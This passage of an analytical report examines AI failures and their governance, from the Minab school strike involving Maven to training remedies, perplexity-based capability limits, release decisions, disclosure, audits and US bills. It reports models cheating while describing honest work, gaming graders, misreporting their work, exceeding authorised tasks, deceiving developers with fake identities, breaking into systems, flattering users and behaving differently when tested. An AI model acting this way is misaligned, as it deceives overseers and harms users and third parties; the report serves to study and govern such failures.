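Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the school. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error, but the remaining staff could not have checked every target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one review took four hours, 20 people would need 25 working days to review 1,000 targets.

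That pace matters even if AI makes no mistakes of its own. If 99.9 percent of the entries in a database are correct, a campaign that strikes 100 targets will probably hit no wrong ones. US forces had struck 13,000 targets by 6 April, and at the same error rate about 13 of those would be wrong unless someone checked the entries first.

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. But after the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, offers one reason the feature wasn't added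 earlier. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

Anthropic's Claude was one of the models inside Maven. In *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Manson and Chang that the company did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies and that he thought the military had followed its principle that a human makes the final decision. It is hard to see how he could be confident of that without knowing how the military had used the model.

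If a person did make the final decision, that did not prevent the strike on the school. Crootof points to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when one's job is to correct it. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's computer displayed it as a fighter jet. The crew had data showing that the aircraft was far too large to be a fighter. At Minab, the reviewers may have had no contradictory information on their screens. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that they would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared recent images with older ones.

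On this evidence, the Minab strike is a poor example of failure caused by strong optimisation. No published account describes a model raising a score at the expense of its purpose, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. The known causes are an outdated record, a lack of time and misplaced trust. Staff expected Maven to perform a check that it did not perform, but it may still have worked as its developers intended.

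The case for a governance failure is much stronger. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a competent commander who insisted on a basic check could have learned that the target was a school. United Nations investigators said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

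Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI is only one part of a larger targeting system. Optimisation may have played a part in that larger system. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. A count of targets is a proxy for that success, and an organisation can optimise it too hard without training any network. This explanation fits the rush before the attack, but nobody has shown that commanders included the school to raise the count.

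Better images might not have helped if staff had left a language model to interpret them. In November, the testing company Vals gave models from eight developers satellite images of the site taken as recently as 2025, and many of the models repeatedly classified the school as a military target. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did so more often than any other model. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation. Opus 5.5 came out after the strike, so its result isn't evidence of what happened in February.

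The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If they show that a model inside Maven ranked the site highly despite information that it was a school, there will also be a technical failure to explain.

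## What follows for training, release and use

Developers, regulators and customers each have a chance to stop a fault before it does serious harm. A developer who removes the fault during training protects every later user, but knows little about how those users will work with the system. A customer such as a hospital knows its own patients and procedures but cannot retrain the model.

### Changing how models are trained

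Early stopping is the easiest remedy for overoptimisation. The developer keeps a version of the model from near the point where the true score peaks. Two results support this approach: the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, and the theorem that an agent with limited information about people's wishes does better under moderate optimisation pressure.

The proxy score does not show the peak, however, so somebody has to judge the model's answers during training. Suppose people prefer one version's answers to reference answers 60 percent of the time, and a later version's 57 percent of the time. The developer needs at least 2,000 judgements of each version to tell that decline from chance. Early stopping also cannot remove bad behaviour the model learned before the peak.

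A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the one it started from, addresses the same failure and had much the same effect in Gao's experiments. But it depends only on how much the model has changed, regardless of whether the change does harm. Suppose the original model would have reported a failed test as "passed" one time in ten. Always writing "passed" adds 2.3 nats of divergence. A harmless shift in style that adds 0.01 nats per word adds 10 nats over a 1,000-word answer, so its penalty is more than four times as large. The penalty may even make cheating harder to detect, since some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained with a stronger penalty still cheated while describing honest work.

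More preference data lets a developer optimise harder before the true score falls, but with steeply diminishing returns. Fresh data may help more than extra data of the old kind. In Gans's example, the trick answer made up 2 percent of the model's ordinary output and 23 percent after strong optimisation. Raters who judged 100 answers from the optimised model would have about 23 chances to mark the trick down, compared with two before optimisation. This helps only if the raters recognise the trick. OpenAI used fresher data and users' own ratings in its GPT-4o update, and the model became more flattering.

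Early stopping, a KL penalty and better data do not remove an agent's incentive to cheat when it cannot do a task honestly. Apollo Research recommends finding the training pressure behind an unwanted trait and addressing that pressure. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began rewarding agents for admitting failure, which is a remedy of this kind.

The right reward for admitting failure depends on how often graders catch cheating. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failed attempt or a detected cheat earns 0, and an admission of failure earns r. If graders catch half of all cheats, cheating earns 0.5 on average, so r must be above 0.5 to discourage it. But the agent will then also admit failure whenever its honest attempt is less than 50 percent likely to pass, and users will lose many answers that would have been right. If graders catch 95 percent of cheats, r can be as low as 0.06, and the agent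 will withhold only attempts that have almost no chance of passing. Rewarding honest failure therefore works best for developers who are good at catching cheats.

A developer could instead break some tasks on purpose and reward admissions of failure only on those tasks. But a model may learn to recognise artificial obstacles and behave honestly only when it meets one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models are getting better at noticing obstacles that seem designed to test them.

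Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules would have covered most of Anthropic's cases of persistence. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows how well models will follow it. A written rule also constrains a model only as far as training rewards following it, as the Broken Promises test showed with o3.

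### Limiting how capable models become

A company that trains more cautiously may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. To address this problem, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if people could not understand it.

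They suggest using perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. On a text it has not seen, the model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The average of the negative logs of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

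OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but researchers have tracked loss for years, and it has kept falling as models improved. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than people learn to oversee the results.

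Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

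Kaplan supports the first objection largely with OpenAI's figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports how four OpenAI models compare on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of finished models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
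| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher because of reinforcement learning done after the loss was measured. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too. Pachocki had acknowledged this problem, and his proposal also includes "other measurements", so Kaplan's figures are much stronger evidence against a limit on loss alone than against OpenAI's proposal.

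The objection about reinforcement learning follows from the first. If developers are not allowed to pretrain a better model, they can still get more out of an existing one by training it harder against a reward, and o3 came to favour its grader during that stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Those scores are weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer, because they cover four models that presumably differ in more than size, and Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison.

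Perplexity is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for danger. A limit on perplexity would give some of the best-resourced companies in the world a reason to game it. Unusually, a developer near the limit would want a capable model with a poor score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability.

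An auditor would spot that trick at once, but other changes have innocent explanations. Suppose a developer cuts text into longer tokens, so that the same document has 20 percent fewer of them. If the model predicts the document exactly as well as before, its loss per token rises from 0.70 to 0.875, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. The developer might have made the change to speed the model up. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem. Larsen and colleagues mention other changes that are harder to judge, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

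The limit is also hard to set. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Lowering loss from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only an eighth if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, lowering the limit by the same amount would be riskier near the floor.

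Larsen and colleagues also describe a problem they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and a company could use them all at once if the limit ended or the company broke the agreement. If methods improved by 20 percent a month, six months of unused improvements would amount to a threefold gain. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would gain time and developers could improve the standard later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better pretraining.

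Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability score for finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside each company to check the figures. He also favours a delay before developers use a new model to help build its successor. Unlike a limit on loss, his measures would catch o3, but they are proxies too. A developer could lower a capability score by postponing some training until after the test. A limit on computing power would be no easier to use, since Kaplan discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

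Both sides accept that no single number is enough. They may find it harder to agree on who does the measuring. Citing Reuters, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Kaplan's auditors are at least a partial answer, because without independent verification every company would report a figure it had strong reasons to distort.

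### Holding back a model that fails its tests

A developer can also decide whether to release each model separately. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

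Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, by becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A reward for honest failure has to balance the same two aims, and the training here seems to have balanced them badly.

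A release gate is mainly a remedy for governance failure. It keeps a faulty model from the public but doesn't fix the fault. In this case, OpenAI acted on the warning signs, as it had not with GPT-4o, and withheld the model even though its developer conference was a day away and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. One decision doesn't show that OpenAI would do the same again, but it does show that a company under heavy commercial pressure can sometimes hold back a release.

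Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that OpenAI made it. A company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and if one developer waits, its competitors gain by going ahead. Jackson also points to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

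If a company decides whether to release a new model mostly by checking that it is no worse than the last one, the company comes to accept the last model's faults as normal, as NASA did with damaged O-rings. The simulations don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would do such things in ordinary use, but they do show that a model with serious faults can be approved for release.

OpenAI also planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation. Retraining after a failed test is sensible, but a model can learn to pass the company's own tests and may still have the underlying fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's benchmark is useful because the test isn't OpenAI's own, although OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer.

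OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment tests are proxies for behaviour in situations it cannot test. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about their evaluation respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaves well only for graders would be expected to do the opposite. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. However, the study covered only one kind of warning, and a model might treat other tests differently. Monitoring is also imperfect, so a release check that relies on it will sometimes pass a faulty model.

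A safety review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, since most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These measures respond directly to what went wrong in July, but they slow OpenAI's releases, and the company still reviews itself.

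### Telling other people what went wrong

In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, along with six cases. Disclosure addresses governance failure, because customers and other developers cannot guard against behaviour they don't know about. It may also prompt them to look for the same fault. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

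Six cases can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. To estimate that, outsiders would also need to know how much activity the company had searched and which cases it had left out. The company that finds a case usually decides whether to publish it, and may publish it late. According to Jackson, OpenAI seems to have waited weeks before telling officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data.

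A careful search for incidents makes a company look worse. If Anthropic had stopped looking after its first search, it would have had one fewer break-in to report. If customers or regulators treat the number of disclosed incidents as a measure of safety, they will reward companies for not looking. They would learn more by asking how a company searches, how quickly it warns the people affected, and what it changes afterwards. Companies should also warn victims before writing a public report. The Philadelphia police needed to know that one tip was false, and a full explanation of why Claude had sent it could have waited.

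### Checks from outside

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

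This addresses Jackson's objection only in part. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. An auditor hired by a company can also lose the contract. NASA had a similar problem, because its safety teams got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Access matters as much as independence. The limits that OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research left out the company's safeguards and response, and an audit with those limits would miss most governance failures.

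Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as they stood on 4 December 2026, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What distinguishes it |
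|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

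The MONITOR Act addresses Jackson's point most directly, because companies could no longer approve their own releases. But requiring approval before release would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's tests in July. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to notice trouble inside a company, and its liability rule would give developers a financial reason to prevent it, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A regulator could also become reluctant to change its tests, and developers would then train models to pass them.

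There is no direct evidence yet of how well any of these laws would work for frontier AI. The main argument for them is that competing companies may all skip tests unless someone requires them to test. It is uncertain whether Congress will act. AP expects Democrats to have a new opportunity when they take control next year, but with slow progress and resistance from Trump.

Some US states already have laws governing AI developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires big developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any critical incident (Tam, *United States*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law protects whistleblowers and covers internal channels for reporting risks. A whistleblower may be more useful than an auditor when the important fact is that a manager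 ignored a warning.

### What a hospital, bank or ministry should ask

Customers usually cannot see how a developer trained a system, but they can ask what score the developer trained it to raise. For example, a program that learned to predict the diagnoses in old medical records may also have learned to miss what doctors missed. A hospital considering such a program should ask when it could score well and still lead to poor care, then look for those cases in its own records.

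The hospital should also ask the supplier for evidence from work like its own, and for the number of systems or versions the supplier tried before choosing this one. The hospital can then run the program for a few months without showing the results to staff, and compare those results with what happened to the patients. Doing this with Epic's sepsis program would have revealed the missed cases before anyone relied on it. The trial needs enough serious cases to be informative, so it may take much longer than a trial of the same size in a shop.

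Test results apply to the version tested. The cheating rates that TechRadar reports vary widely between models, so a bank choosing an agent should ask for the rate for the exact model it will use, tested with the same tools and instructions. It should also ask who can change the model after the sale. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached users within two days. A bank would want notice of such a change, time to repeat its tests, and the right to keep using the old version in the meantime.

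Tam advises companies to restrict what AI systems may do, to have a way of suspending them, and to review contracts for safety and reporting duties. Restrictions are especially useful because they work even if nobody knows how often the system fails. Suppose a bank's agent can make 500 payments an hour, software caps each payment at £1,000, and staff can stop the agent within two hours. The bank can lose at most £1 million before staff stop the agent. If that is too much, the bank can lower the cap or allow fewer payments an hour. Instructing the agent not to exceed £1,000 per payment would not guarantee this limit.

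A ministry that uses a system to assess benefit claims should ask who will check the system's decisions and whether those people will have time. If the system handles 1,000 claims a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all needs about 34 full-time staff. Five people could check 150. The ministry might reasonably check every refusal and a random sample of the rest, but it should not tell the public that a person reviews each decision. The ministry also needs to know what the system does not check. Some US military staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and a written list of the checks it did not perform might have corrected that expectation.

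Somebody at the ministry must have the authority to switch the system off without first proving that it is faulty. That authority means little if nobody there still knows how to assess claims, so the ministry should practise working without the system while it is still running well. The contract should also require the supplier to report incidents elsewhere that might affect the system.

Finally, each organisation should ask which figure its managers will use to judge the system. If the ministry counts claims closed per week, a wrong refusal raises the figure as much as a correct one, and more than a difficult claim that takes a month to settle. Counting successful appeals as well would reveal some wrong refusals, but not those that people do not appeal.
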